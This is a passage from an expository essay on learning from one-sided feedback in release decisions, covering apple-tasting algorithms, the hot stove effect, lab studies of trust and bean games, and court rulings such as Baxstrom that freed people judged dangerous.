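Grant and Leslie place apple tasting in a wider family of problems with partial feedback, in which the extra loss stays constant or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. Apple tasting belongs to the √T group, which theorists label "easy". Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling, which draws one set of risk weights at random from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if those weights were true. A favourable draw sometimes leads to the release of a person who seems slightly too risky, and these experiments become rarer as the beliefs become firmer. In their simulations,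 fast approximations of Thompson sampling outperformed older algorithms based on confidence limits. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* proposes two algorithms, one based on confidence limits and the other on ordinary regression.

A court might object to releasing people by lottery. Raman and colleagues found a non-random rule for problems like the one with a single safe kind. The learner counts how often it has passed over each possibility, and tests a possibility once its count reaches √T. Over 10,000 cases, this rule makes at most 201 mistakes. Chase and Mehalel (2024) extended the result in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* by showing that whenever a perfect rule exists and a randomised learner can succeed, a deterministic learner can too, though its guarantee is weaker by a factor of about √(log T).

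Choosing the order of cases helps in some problems. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the next case, as an employer might choose whom to interview first. If a perfect rule exists, mistakes can then grow at a fourth rate, no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But searching for one safe kind among many still leads to about √T mistakes, because no ordering reveals which kind is safe.

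All these guarantees apply to long runs of cases in which the best rule stays the same and each outcome is known before the next decision. A parole board waits years for outcomes, and laws and supervision change in the meantime. The theory is therefore more useful as evidence that experimenting is necessary than as a guide to how much a board needs.

### The hot stove effect

Few organisations experiment in this way. Most repeat what seems to work and drop what seems not to. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that this habit alone can make people and institutions look averse to risk and change, even if they are not cautious by nature. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

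Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the mechanism as an asymmetry in error correction. A learner keeps choosing an option it overrates, and experience brings the estimate down, but it avoids an option it underrates, so that estimate stays where it is.

Denrell extends the theory to learners who choose the disappointing option less often but do not avoid it completely, and the effect still occurs. Suppose a board releases ten people from a group whose true failure rate is 10%. If two or more fail, it releases only two people from the group the next year; otherwise it releases ten again. The board then pools the results of both years. Averaged over many such boards, the estimated failure rate is 11.2%. Bad first years get too much weight because the boards that had them collect little new evidence to dilute them.

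### A board that starts with the right estimate

The bias is larger when a board stops completely. Suppose a board is considering a new group of prisoners, and its uncertainty about their failure rate follows a Beta(1,9) distribution. This has the same weight as ten earlier releases with one failure. After further releases, the board's estimate is

(1 + failures) / (10 + releases)

The board begins at 10% and releases people from the group as long as its estimate is no higher than 15%.

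If the first release fails, the estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%, and the board stops. It also stops if the first failure comes on the second release (2/12) or the third (2/13), because both estimates are above 15%. If the first three releases succeed and the fourth fails, the estimate is 2/14, or 14.3%, and the board continues. A second failure ends releases if it comes by the ninth release, a third if it comes by the sixteenth, and so on.

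If the group's true failure rate is 10%, as the board believed at the start, the chance of at least one failure in the first three releases is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The chance that the board has stopped by a later point can be calculated in the same way:

| By release number | Boards that have stopped, true rate 10% | Boards that have stopped, true rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 9 | 35% | 66% |
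| 16 | 40% | 77% |
| 23 | 43% | 83% |
| 29 | 45% | 86% |
| Eventually | About 50% | 100% |

The last column describes a group that is more dangerous than the board thinks. The board's mistake about this group is temporary, because the observed failure rate approaches 20% as releases accumulate, so the estimate must eventually cross 15%. About half of all boards make a permanent mistake about the 10% group, and after that, nine in ten of their denials to that group are unnecessary.

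However, the table shows that most boards that stop releasing the 10% group do so early. Those that get through the first few dozen releases usually keep releasing it indefinitely, and their estimates settle near the true rate. One-sided feedback alone makes half the boards strict and half lenient, even though all began with identical beliefs.

The boards that stop releasing people from a group are drawing a reasonable conclusion from the evidence they have. If the true failure rates of different groups vary as the Beta(1,9) distribution implies, the groups abandoned after a single failed release have an average failure rate of 18%, which is what the boards believe. But 46% of those groups have a true rate of 15% or less, and the boards can't find out which ones because they no longer release anyone from them.

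*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out what a board should do if it also cares about later cases. A successful release scores 1 − c, a failed release scores −c and a denial scores zero, where c is the lowest acceptable success rate. For the board with a 15% threshold, c is 0.85. Wei gives every denial the same score because its true value depends on an outcome nobody sees.

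Suppose the first release has failed. The board could stop, for a value of 0, or release the next 20 people whatever happens and then decide permanently, continuing only if its estimate of the failure rate has fallen to 15% or less. If each case counts 1% less than the one before, the 20 releases have an expected loss of 0.58 and the later releases have an expected gain of 1.63. The trial is worth more than stopping, even though the board expects to lose on each of the 20 releases.

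Wei proves that the best policy in such a problem is lenient at first and approaches the ordinary threshold as evidence builds up. Under this policy, a board that discounts the future may still stop releasing people for good, since information about the distant future is worth little to it. If the board weights all future cases equally, every best policy keeps some chance of release, whatever the evidence so far. Thompson sampling also keeps some chance of release, and after the failed first release it would release the next person with a probability of 46%.

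Even a board that learns optimally becomes stricter with a new kind of case over time, so a falling release rate in real data is not by itself evidence of a bias toward caution.

### A threshold that only tightens

Unlike the hot stove effect, the ratchet toward caution changes the threshold rather than the estimate of risk, so it can operate even if every risk score is correct.

Suppose a board hears 1,000 cases a year, with true risks spread evenly from 0% to 50%. It knows each person's risk and begins with a threshold of 15%. After every failure it lowers the threshold by 1% of its current value, and it never raises it. If h is the threshold, the board releases 2,000h people a year. Their average risk is h/2, so about 1,000h² of them fail. The threshold then falls roughly as follows:

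| Years elapsed | Release threshold | Releases per year | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 300 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 166 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 6.4% | 128 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 4.7% | 95 | 2.3 |

The decline slows, because a stricter board has fewer failures to react to, but it never reverses. Someone who looked only at failures would see steady improvement. By the twentieth year, the board has about 20 fewer failures a year than at the start and about 205 more denials, roughly 185 of them unnecessary.

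The claim that oversight grows steadily more cautious when it learns only from visible failures is true of this board, but missing outcomes are only part of the explanation. The board also ignores every success it sees, about 12 for each failure in its first year. The Beta(1,9) board has the same one-sided feedback but counts its successes, and about half of such boards keep releasing people from the 10% group.

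### What stops the ratchet

Successes can hold the threshold steady even if they carry much less weight than failures. In the example, the threshold would stay near 15% if each success raised it by about a twelfth as much as each failure lowered it. If the threshold dropped below that level, successes would become relatively more common and push it back up. This remedy works only while the board still releases some members of a group, because it gets no successes from a group it has stopped releasing.

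A board that starts with a reliable base rate is less likely to abandon a group because of early bad luck. If the Beta(1,9) board had started with a Beta(10,90) belief, its estimate would still have been 10%, but with the weight of 100 earlier releases. One failure would then raise the estimate only to 10.9%, and about 1% of boards would ever abandon a group with a true rate of 10%. However, a base rate from people whom another board released selectively may not fit the group now under consideration.

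A board that has stopped releasing people from a group can resume learning about that group through deliberate exploration. If the board's first release failed, it needs three successes in a row to bring its estimate back below 15%. A group with a true failure rate of 10% has a 73% chance of producing them. If the board released one in 50 of the people it would otherwise deny, three such releases would take about 150 cases. Random release raises legal and ethical questions, but the theory does not require randomness, as the deterministic rules show.

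Crowding limits the ratchet. If the prison in the example had room for only 850 of the 1,000 people, the board would have to release at least 150, and the threshold could not fall below 7.5%. The extra releases would also show how some people the board wanted to detain behave after release. However, the limit would not change the board's inclinations, so new prison places would let the threshold fall again.

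New members may bring beliefs unaffected by their predecessors' bad luck. If three successive boards each start afresh with a Beta(1,9) belief about the 10% group, the chance that all three abandon it is about one in eight. But replacement also discards favourable experience. A board that has seen 100 releases go well is unlikely to abandon the group, whereas newcomers who ignore that record have about an even chance of abandoning it. Replacement makes no difference if new members adopt their colleagues' estimates.

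### Missing information, blame and values

A low release rate can have causes that look alike in the records but call for different remedies. Take a person whose true risk is 10%:

| Reason for denial | Estimated risk | Release threshold | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 18%, after one unlucky release | 15% | Outcomes for similar people after release |
| Unequal blame | 10% | 5%, because members fear blame for a failure 19 times as much as blame for an unnecessary denial | Protection from blame, or public attention to unnecessary denials |
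| A considered view of costs | 10% | 9%, because the policy treats a failure as ten times as bad as an unnecessary denial | A change in the policy or the values behind it |

Better information would help in the case of the unlucky release. It would do little for members who already know the risk and fear the consequences of a failure, unless it also reached the people who might blame them. Under the considered policy, the denial isn't an error in the policy-based sense, although it will be unnecessary nine times in ten.

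A constant fear of blame or a constant strict policy does not produce a ratchet. If a board always fears blame for a failed release 19 times as much as it fears detaining someone needlessly, its threshold will stay at 5%. The threshold keeps falling only if each new failure adds to the fear and quiet periods do not reduce it. Whether real decision-makers react this way is a psychological and institutional question, which experiments can examine by varying what people see separately from what they are blamed for.

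### Retraining a risk score on its own releases

An agency that regularly updates a risk score can create the same loop without any human reaction. The score influences who gets released, the releases produce outcomes, and the developers fit the next version to those outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies this loop in the harder case where people also change in response to the model. Earlier theory showed that when everyone's outcome is observed, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population's response is mild enough, but this guarantee no longer holds when the model is retrained only on accepted cases.

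In the paper's small counterexample, retraining pushes a model's one adjustable number to its maximum, even though nobody would ever fail. In a parole version, 90% of prisoners belong to one group and 10% to another. Suppose the initial predicted chance of success is 27% for the larger group and 73% for the smaller, and the board releases only people with a predicted chance of at least 50%. Each retraining then widens the gap between the two groups' predictions. Once the number reaches 5, the larger group's predicted chance of success is below 1%.

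This goes beyond the hot stove effect, in which a low estimate does not change. Here the estimate gets worse without a single bad outcome, because the model uses data on released people to update its estimate for everyone else. The example is deliberately extreme: it has a single parameter, so evidence in favor of one group counts as evidence against the other. In a more flexible model, sharing information between groups could just as well correct an overly pessimistic estimate.

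The proposed remedy uses accepted people with similar recorded facts to give each rejected person a range for the probability of success, then trains the model against the worst case in that range. For example, if accepted people with a credit score of 5 repay 80% of the time, and the repayment rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, then the rate for people with a score of 3 is between 50% and 100%. The paper proves that the resulting models stay within a limited distance of the stable model that complete outcomes would give, but not that they converge.

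In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method came closer to the complete-data model than any alternative. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as plain retraining on accepted cases, so a longer history of the same selective records did not help. A doubly robust method failed, probably because a fixed cutoff violates positivity.

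In the main comparison, the researchers assumed that the developers knew how fast the repayment rate could change with the recorded facts. Accepted cases alone cannot establish this limit when the cutoff is fixed. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so the remedy needs the same kind of exploration as apple tasting. Wei cites a similar earlier finding by Kilbertus and colleagues that learning from the results of a fixed cutoff can leave later policies permanently worse than necessary, while a policy with some random acceptance makes it possible to find the best one.

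Unlike the simulated lender, a real detention system lets judges override the score. When judges release some people who score above the cutoff, they provide outcomes that a fully automatic system would lack. But the paper's ranges are based on the assumption that the recorded facts alone determine who is accepted, and that assumption fails when a judge overrides a score because of something seen at a hearing.

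## Laboratory experiments on people who see only some outcomes

The boards in the previous section update their beliefs by formula, but real people may not. In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked why people stay confident in their judgment when studies keep finding it poor. They argued that experience can build confidence without testing the judgment. In their model, people's confidence depends on how often they get positive and negative feedback, and on how much each kind matters. Someone who sees outcomes only for accepted cases will get mostly positive feedback if most cases would have gone well anyway.

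Suppose 800 of 1,000 prisoners would succeed if released. A board that releases 200 of them at random will see about 160 successes. It may credit its own judgment for this 80% success rate, even though it chose at random. It will also have denied release to about 640 prisoners who would have succeeded.

Now suppose the board has a little skill and can sort the prisoners into five groups of 200, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%.

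| Whom the board releases | Success rate it sees | Failures | Unnecessary denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 80% | 200 | 0 |
| The best three groups | 85% | 90 | 290 |
| The best group only | 90% | 20 | 620 |

A stricter board sees a higher success rate among the people it releases, however it weighs failures against unnecessary denials, so a rising success rate does not show that the threshold is right. A good record also encourages the board to trust the judgment behind its denials, although the record does not show how the people it denied would have behaved if released.

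### Trusting strangers

A board can also be too sure of its lenient decisions, so overconfidence does not necessarily make people cautious. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, studied whether one-sided feedback keeps people pessimistic about others, which is closer to caution. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a money game.

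*The Trust Gap*, Dean's summary of the study for a psychology blog, reports that 120 participants could each keep €7.50 or hand it to a stranger. Money handed over grew to €30, and the stranger then either shared it equally or kept it all. A participant who cared only about the average payoff should therefore have trusted anyone with more than a 50% chance of sharing. Participants thought 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove their pessimism.

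Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, in *Trust as a personal resource*, describe three versions of the experiment, each with 56 videos:

- Participants who got no feedback remained too pessimistic.
- Participants who learned what a stranger had done only after trusting that stranger also remained too pessimistic.
- Participants who got feedback on every stranger became much less pessimistic. According to Dean, their estimate rose to 71%, and they handed over the money 70.1% of the time.

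Unlike a court, the researchers could give full feedback, because a stranger's choice did not depend on whether the participant trusted them.

Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that the bias "vanished" with full feedback. The original abstract reports only a reduction, which fits Dean's figures better, since 71% is still nine points too low.

Participants were already pessimistic before they saw any videos, and one-sided feedback did not correct this. However, the published accounts do not report that it made anyone more pessimistic than having no feedback. The experiment is therefore evidence that excessive caution can persist under one-sided feedback, but it does not show that the caution grows.

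For a follow-up with a repeated game, Fetchenhauer and colleagues expected trust and trustworthiness to decline steadily when players learned nothing about their partners' behaviour, and to rise steadily when players were told how their partners behaved. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* gives these predictions, from a 2010 conference, but no results.

### Learning about beans

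Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied the same problem with a computer game in which players judged beans instead of strangers. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and players decided whether to eat each one. A good bean added 10 units of energy, a bad bean removed 10, and each turn used one unit. Players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it.

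The researchers arranged the beans so that no simple rule, such as "more speckles are worse", would work, so players had to learn about each kind separately. After three rounds with the same 36 beans, the players classified beans as good or bad without feedback.

In the first experiment, 88 students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. The gap probably has the same cause as the asymmetry in the hot stove effect, since players who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and never discovered their mistake. Players probably made these mistakes at first because they confused similar beans. Bad luck was not the cause, because beans of a given kind always had the same effect.

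The second experiment, with 208 students, tested another possible explanation, that people pay more attention to bad outcomes. Half the players were told what effect each refused bean would have had. They learned about good and bad beans equally well, which they should not have done if attention were the cause. Describing the game as a chance to win points or as a risk of losing them made no difference.

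The players' answers matched the true values about equally well with one-sided and full feedback. One-sided feedback mainly changed the kind of mistake they made. A test of overall accuracy could miss this difference, which matters a great deal to someone who is wrongly detained.

Players tended to classify unfamiliar beans as bad, including beans that were equally similar to known good and bad ones. This tendency was about as strong with full feedback as without it. If parole commissioners have a similar tendency, they might be too pessimistic about unfamiliar kinds of prisoner even if they knew every outcome.

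Two further experiments changed how willing players were to take risks. In one, 130 students played the game and also solved mazes. For the first group, the game was about winning points and the mazes showed an animal looking for food. For the second, the game was about avoiding losses and the animal was escaping a predator. The first group accepted 69% of the beans and the second 56%. The first group also showed a smaller gap between how well they learned about bad beans and good ones.

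The other experiment, with 137 students, varied the points for accepting good and bad beans. When a good bean earned players 10 points and a bad one lost them 2, they accepted 73% of the beans. When a good bean earned 2 and a bad one lost 10, they accepted 63%, and their accuracy at recognising good beans fell further below their accuracy at recognising bad ones. Changing the points therefore affected what players learned as well as what they chose. Fear of blame could have the same effect in release decisions, because a commissioner who releases fewer people for that reason also sees fewer successes.

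### Inherited warnings

The last bean experiment tested what happens when someone starts with a false belief. Before playing, 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some students read that these beans were good and others read that they were bad, and either claim could be true or false. A second note, supposedly from someone who had followed the advice, confirmed it.

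Players who had read that bad beans were good soon discovered the error. By their fourth encounter with such a bean, they avoided it as often as players who had been correctly warned. Players who had read that good beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters, though a minority tried them anyway. Among all the players for whom these beans were good, those who ate them more often classified them much more accurately afterwards.

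The warning had to be believable. An earlier version with a milder note and no confirmation had no overall effect, and the pattern appeared only among the roughly half of players who followed the advice at first.

The results suggest that new board members who adopt their colleagues' estimates will mainly preserve the ones that overstate a group's risk. They would usually discover an estimate that understates the risk, because it leads to releases whose outcomes they can see. This would take longer than in the game, where players learn a bean's value from one taste, because a single release is weak evidence about a whole group's risk.

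### Filling in the missing outcomes

Participants who got one-sided feedback in the trust experiment stayed pessimistic, which is puzzling. A participant who trusted 28 of the 56 strangers, choosing no better than chance, would have seen about 22 of the 28 share the money. Simply averaging those outcomes should have raised the participant's estimate to about 80%.

One explanation is that people fill in missing outcomes themselves. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people partly reconstructed their experience of a decision task from their general knowledge of it, in addition to recording the outcomes they saw. Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin (2010), in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, ran three more experiments, and the results supported the idea that people who get no feedback store the outcome they think most likely.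 In the researchers' model, people judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, so an imagined outcome can affect later judgments much as a real one does.

If the participant in the trust game assumed all 28 untrusted strangers would have kept the money, the estimate would be 22 out of 56, or about 40%. The experiment did not test this explanation. Participants may instead have given betrayals extra weight, or believed they had picked out the honest strangers.

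Filling in missing outcomes does not always do harm. Elwin and colleagues found that people performed no worse after learning from selective feedback, contrary to a common concern. This finding conflicts less with the bean experiments than it seems to, because one-sided feedback did not reduce overall learning there either. Accurate general knowledge can make up for missing outcomes, but in the bean game, knowing about one kind of bean helped little with another.

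Whether filling in is better than simple averaging depends on what the rejected cases are really like. Let s be the share of people released, p the success rate among them, and u the unknown success rate among the people detained. Then:

- the true overall success rate is sp + (1 − s)u;
- an average of the observed outcomes gives p, which is too high by (1 − s)(p − u) if the detained are riskier;
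- counting every detained person as a failure gives sp, which is too low by (1 − s)u.

Filling in is therefore more accurate when u is less than half of p. In the example of the board that hears 1,000 cases, s is 20% and p is 82.5%, so the dividing line is about 41%:

| True success rate of the detained | True overall rate | Average of observed outcomes | Every denial counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
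| 20% | 32.5% | 82.5% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 64.5% | 82.5% | 16.5% |

A board that assumes the people it denied release would have failed gets closer to the truth if most of its denials were necessary. If most were unnecessary, the assumption hides the mistake, because the board counts each assumed failure as further evidence that it was right.

This calculation assumes that people treat "too risky to release" as if it meant "would have failed". The two are very different when the release threshold is low. Take the board from the previous section that stopped releasing people when one failure raised its estimate to 2/11, or 18%, above its threshold of 15%. Suppose it then denies three more people from the same group:

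| How the board treats the three denials | New estimate of the failure rate | What the board does next |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 2/11 = 18% | Keeps denying release |
| Counts them as failures | 5/14 = 36% | Keeps denying release, with a higher estimate of risk |
| Counts them as successes, the likelier outcome at a risk of 18% | 2/14 = 14% | Starts releasing people again |
| Counts each as 18% of a failure | 18% | Keeps denying release, with more confidence |

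Taken literally, the finding that people store the most likely outcome when they don't see the real one would help this board recover from its bad luck. But the board would recover by counting successes it never observed, so it would do the same if the group's true failure rate were 30%.

If the board counts denials as failures, its estimate of risk rises without any new failures. Unlike the ratchet toward caution, this could continue even if the board released no one. Less obviously, counting each denial in proportion to the current estimate makes successful releases lower the estimate more slowly. After 100 such denials, the board would need 24 successful releases, instead of three, to bring its estimate below 15%.

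### From the laboratory to a parole board

The participants in the bean experiments were students, but there is evidence that experienced managers are also too pessimistic about strangers. Fetchenhauer and colleagues had senior executives of an international bank play the trust game in 51 seminars, and in every seminar the executives underestimated other people's trustworthiness by at least 15%. The seminars did not compare different kinds of feedback, so they do not show that one-sided feedback causes the pessimism. The result also may not apply to people who decide whether to release prisoners, since bankers do not make such decisions in their work.

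The experiments isolate the effect of information by keeping the stakes low. A wrong decision loses the participant a few euros or points, but it hurts nobody and brings no public blame. Differences between the feedback groups therefore cannot come from differences in blame. However, the experiments cannot show how much missing information affects a commissioner who also faces blame, or who thinks a crime too serious for release at any level of risk.

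Pessimistic beliefs also affect decisions less than one might expect. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer's *Trust versus Rationality* describes two earlier studies in which participants put the chance that a partner would return money at 45% and 59% on average. The actual rates were 79% and 90%. Given these beliefs and the odds they would accept in a simple gamble, only 30% of participants should have trusted their partner, but 64% did in one study and 56% in the other. The researchers attribute this to a social norm that made most participants reluctant to question a partner's character by refusing to trust them.

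Because of this norm, people in the laboratory see more outcomes than they would if they acted on their beliefs alone. Parole commissioners are unlikely to feel the same reluctance to question an applicant's character, since doing so is part of their job. They also often decide in panels, and Dunning and colleagues cite evidence that people trust less after discussing the decision in a group than when deciding alone. Both differences suggest that a parole board would experiment less than the participants did.

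Feedback on parole decisions also differs from feedback in the bean game, where good results appeared on the screen as promptly and clearly as bad ones. A parole board may hear when someone it released is arrested, but a success consists of years without an arrest. A board that relies on what it happens to hear may therefore miss many of its successes, although it could find them by requesting arrest records for everyone it has released.

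## Court orders that freed people judged dangerous

A board can learn from arrest records how the people it refused to release behave at liberty only if someone overrules it. Courts have occasionally freed a whole class of these people at once, usually because of a legal defect unrelated to how dangerous any of them were.

In the notation used earlier, the original decision D is still 0, but the court order reveals Y* anyway. Researchers can then observe the failure rate of the detained, P(Y* = 1 | D = 0), without choosing a multiple or assuming that released people resemble detained ones. The observed rate is a fair test of the original decisions only under certain conditions:

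- The order frees everyone in the class, or leaves some people out for reasons unrelated to risk.
- Release comes soon after the decision to detain, before age or illness changes the person.
- The freed people live at liberty on roughly the terms an ordinary release would have brought.
- The original decision rested on a prediction of danger, not on the seriousness of the crime.

To find out whether the decision-makers could tell who was dangerous, researchers also need a comparison group of similar people whom the same decision-makers chose to release, followed for the same length of time.

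Four American rulings have produced evidence of this kind, though none meets every condition. (Expiry releases and Georgia's mass release of 1981 reveal outcomes in a similar way.)

| Ruling | Who had confined them | People affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom v. Herold (1966) | Psychiatrists at New York's secure hospitals | 967 | Transfer to civil hospitals |
| Dixon (1971) | A maximum-security hospital in Pennsylvania | 586 | Release from that hospital |
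| Injunction against New York's juvenile detention law (early 1980s) | Family court judges | 74 | Release within hours |
| Unger v. State (2012) | Maryland's parole commission and governors | 237 | A right to a new trial |

### Patients moved out of secure hospitals

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault in 1958, with a maximum sentence of three years. In 1961 the state moved him to Dannemora, a corrections department hospital for prisoners with mental illness. When his sentence ended that December, Dannemora kept him because state psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for a civil hospital, which treated ordinary psychiatric patients. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by confining him without a jury trial or a proper review of whether he was dangerous. A jury then found no need to keep him in hospital. He went free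 that May and died of epileptic seizures a few weeks later.

*Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (Steadman, 1973) describes what happened to the other patients the ruling affected. Starting in March 1966, New York moved 967 people from its two secure hospitals, Dannemora and Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff had feared their arrival. Psychiatrists had approved other patients for transfer but passed over these, in effect refusing them.

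*Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reported no significant problems in the first year. In that time, the civil hospitals released more than 200 of the patients, and only seven were certified as too dangerous for a civil hospital.

Steadman and colleagues began a longer follow-up in 1970. They counted returns to secure hospitals among all 967 patients and coded detailed histories for 246 of them, a random sample of the men plus all 47 women. Their comparison group was the 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the two years before the ruling.

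| Over about four years | Baxstrom patients | Patients transferred earlier with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at transfer | 48 (men), 51 (women) | 58 (men), 64 (women) |
| Had a recorded assault | 20% | 6% |
| Reached the community at some point | 49% | 36% |
| Rearrested, among those who reached the community | 17% | 12% |

Only 26 of the 967, or 2.7%, went back to a secure hospital by 1970. (A later chapter by Steadman gives 24.) In the detailed sample, 121 patients reached the community and spent an average of 28.5 months there. Police arrested 21 of them, and courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanours.

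Steadman explains in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that the assault figure includes attacks that injured nobody but excludes self-defence. Even by this broad measure, keeping all 967 people in secure hospitals would have confined about four who would not attack anyone for each one who would. Steadman concluded that the psychiatrists had been too conservative.

The same table contains some evidence in the psychiatrists' favour, since the patients they had held back were more than three times as likely to have a recorded assault as the patients they had approved. Age probably explains part of this gap, because the approved patients were at least ten years older on average. They also died at a much higher rate, which left them less time to assault anyone.

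Most of the Baxstrom patients were moved to other hospitals in 1966 rather than freed, which limits what their conduct can show. Many lived on open wards, but they still had staff around them. Four years later about half were still in civil hospitals and 14% had died, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972). Returns to secure hospitals are also a weak measure, because they depended on decisions by staff and courts as well as on what patients did.

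The arrest figures also have selective labels, because civil hospital staff chose whom to release. The sample included 125 patients who never reached the community. If they had, the arrest rate for the whole sample could have been anywhere from 9% (if none of them were arrested) to 59% (if all of them were).

Steadman's data suggest that the true figure was nearer the low end. The hospitals released patients with a record of assault in hospital almost as often as patients without one, and release depended more on whether someone outside had kept up an interest in the patient. The released patients were also younger than those who were never released, and younger patients were more likely to be assaultive. If anything, the hospitals may have released the riskier half.

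The patients' age is a separate problem. They had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and their average age at transfer was 47. Their record is a reasonable test of the decision to keep holding them in 1966, but it cannot show that confining them was unnecessary in 1952, when many were in their early thirties. When the director of Matteawan supposed that the researchers wanted all such hospitals closed, Steadman replied that the findings did not imply this. He was then studying 540 defendants whom courts had found unfit for trial. Their average age was 30, and he thought they were more representative of current cases.

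The follow-up also shows that the dangerous minority would have been hard to identify. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* found no factor that significantly set the 26 returned patients apart, though they tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records. On Steadman's 15-point scale of criminal history, the returned patients averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men. But more than 90% of the patients who scored 9 or higher were never returned.

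In a second case, a federal court held in 1971 that the commitments of patients at a maximum-security hospital in Pennsylvania were unconstitutional. The hospital released 586 people whom it did not consider cured. Thornberry and Jacoby followed them through hospital and police records and interviews. In *The Criminally Insane*, they challenge the assumption that people in such hospitals are extraordinarily violent, so doubts about that assumption rest on patients from Pennsylvania as well as New York.

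### When courts choose case by case

A ruling that frees a whole class of people is better evidence than a series of individual releases. Steadman's chapter discusses a study by Kozol and colleagues at a treatment centre in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, where most patients were convicted sex offenders. The clinicians recommended 386 patients for release, and courts freed another 49 against their advice. About 8% of the patients recommended for release later committed a violent offence, compared with 35% of those freed against advice. Kozol and colleagues concluded that dangerousness can be reliably diagnosed.

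Steadman objects that the two groups did not have the same opportunity to offend. At least 82 of the recommended patients had been at liberty for only 5 to 11 months, whereas 18 of the 49 had been at liberty for 18 to 24 months. The time at liberty is unknown for the rest. Even taken at face value, the result means that nearly two-thirds of the patients freed against advice did not commit a violent offence in the period. The courts also heard these cases one at a time. If they freed the patients who seemed safest, those who stayed confined would have been riskier still, and the clinicians' advice may have been better than the 35% figure would imply.

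*Evaluation and Follow-Up of State Hospital Patients Who Had Sanity Hearings*, an older study, allows a rough check on this kind of selection. It covers 73 patients, and courts freed 26 of them. Researchers judged that 44% of those freed adjusted satisfactorily, compared with 42% of the 12 patients who ran away after the courts sent them back to hospital. The groups are tiny, and failing to adjust is not the same as being dangerous, but the courts' choice of whom to free made no visible difference to the rate of satisfactory adjustment.

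Clinical predictions did badly in another comparison Steadman reports. Court-appointed psychiatrists in New York judged whether defendants who were unfit for trial were dangerous. Both groups went to secure hospitals, and many people in each later returned to the community. Police then arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants for a violent crime (14%) and 11 of the 70 others (16%). The psychiatrists seem to have been unable to tell which defendants were dangerous, although hospital staff again had a say in who was released.

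### Young people freed within hours

New York law allowed family court judges to detain a young person before trial if they saw a serious risk of a new crime. In the early 1980s a federal district court issued an injunction against the practice. Judges continued to order detention, and the injunction freed the young people within hours. *Preventive Detention and the Judicial Prediction of Dangerousness for Juveniles* (Fagan and Guggenheim, 1996) used 74 of these cases to test the judges' predictions.

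This setting avoids the main problems with Baxstrom. The young people were not in custody long enough to grow much older, and they returned to the community. The judges had also made an explicit prediction about crime in the near future. Fagan and Guggenheim analysed 69 of the 74 cases and compared them with 64 matched controls whom judges had not ordered to be detained.

| Within 90 days | Ordered detained (69) | Matched controls (64) |
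|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 28 (40.6%) | 10 (15.6%) |
| Rearrested for a violent felony | 13 (18.8%) | 5 (7.8%) |
| Not rearrested | 41 (59.4%) | 54 (84.4%) |

Both sides of the argument about detention can correctly cite these results. The judges had identified a riskier group, with a rearrest rate 2.6 times that of the controls. But of the 69 young people they wanted to detain, 41 were not rearrested in the period. The judges would have held those 41 in order to hold the 28 who were rearrested, 13 of them for a violent felony.

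Whether the orders were mistaken as policy depends on how high a person's risk must be to justify detention. An average risk of 41% is far above a threshold of 15%, but below the one Stevenson and Mayson favour.

The study is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the rearrest rate among those ordered detained runs from about 30% to 52%. The share of unnecessary detentions could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%. The two groups' overall rearrest rates differ by 25 percentage points, with an interval of about 10 to 40, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. For violent felonies the difference is 11 points, and its interval just includes zero. The five cases left out of the analysis matter less, since the rearrest rate among those ordered detained would have been 45% if all five had been rearrested and 38% if none had.

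The matched controls can also be used to estimate the multiple that had to be assumed for the earlier bounds. If the matching was good, the multiple was about 2.6 in this court, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.9.

In the earlier parole board example, a multiple of 2.6 would give the 300 low-risk prisoners whom the board denied a failure rate of 39%, making 183 of the denials unnecessary. Releasing everyone the score favoured would then have raised the failure rate from 17.5% to 30%. A parole board may have better or worse private information than a family court judge, so this example only illustrates scale. But it suggests that assuming a multiple of 1, as ordinary reweighting does, could be badly wrong.

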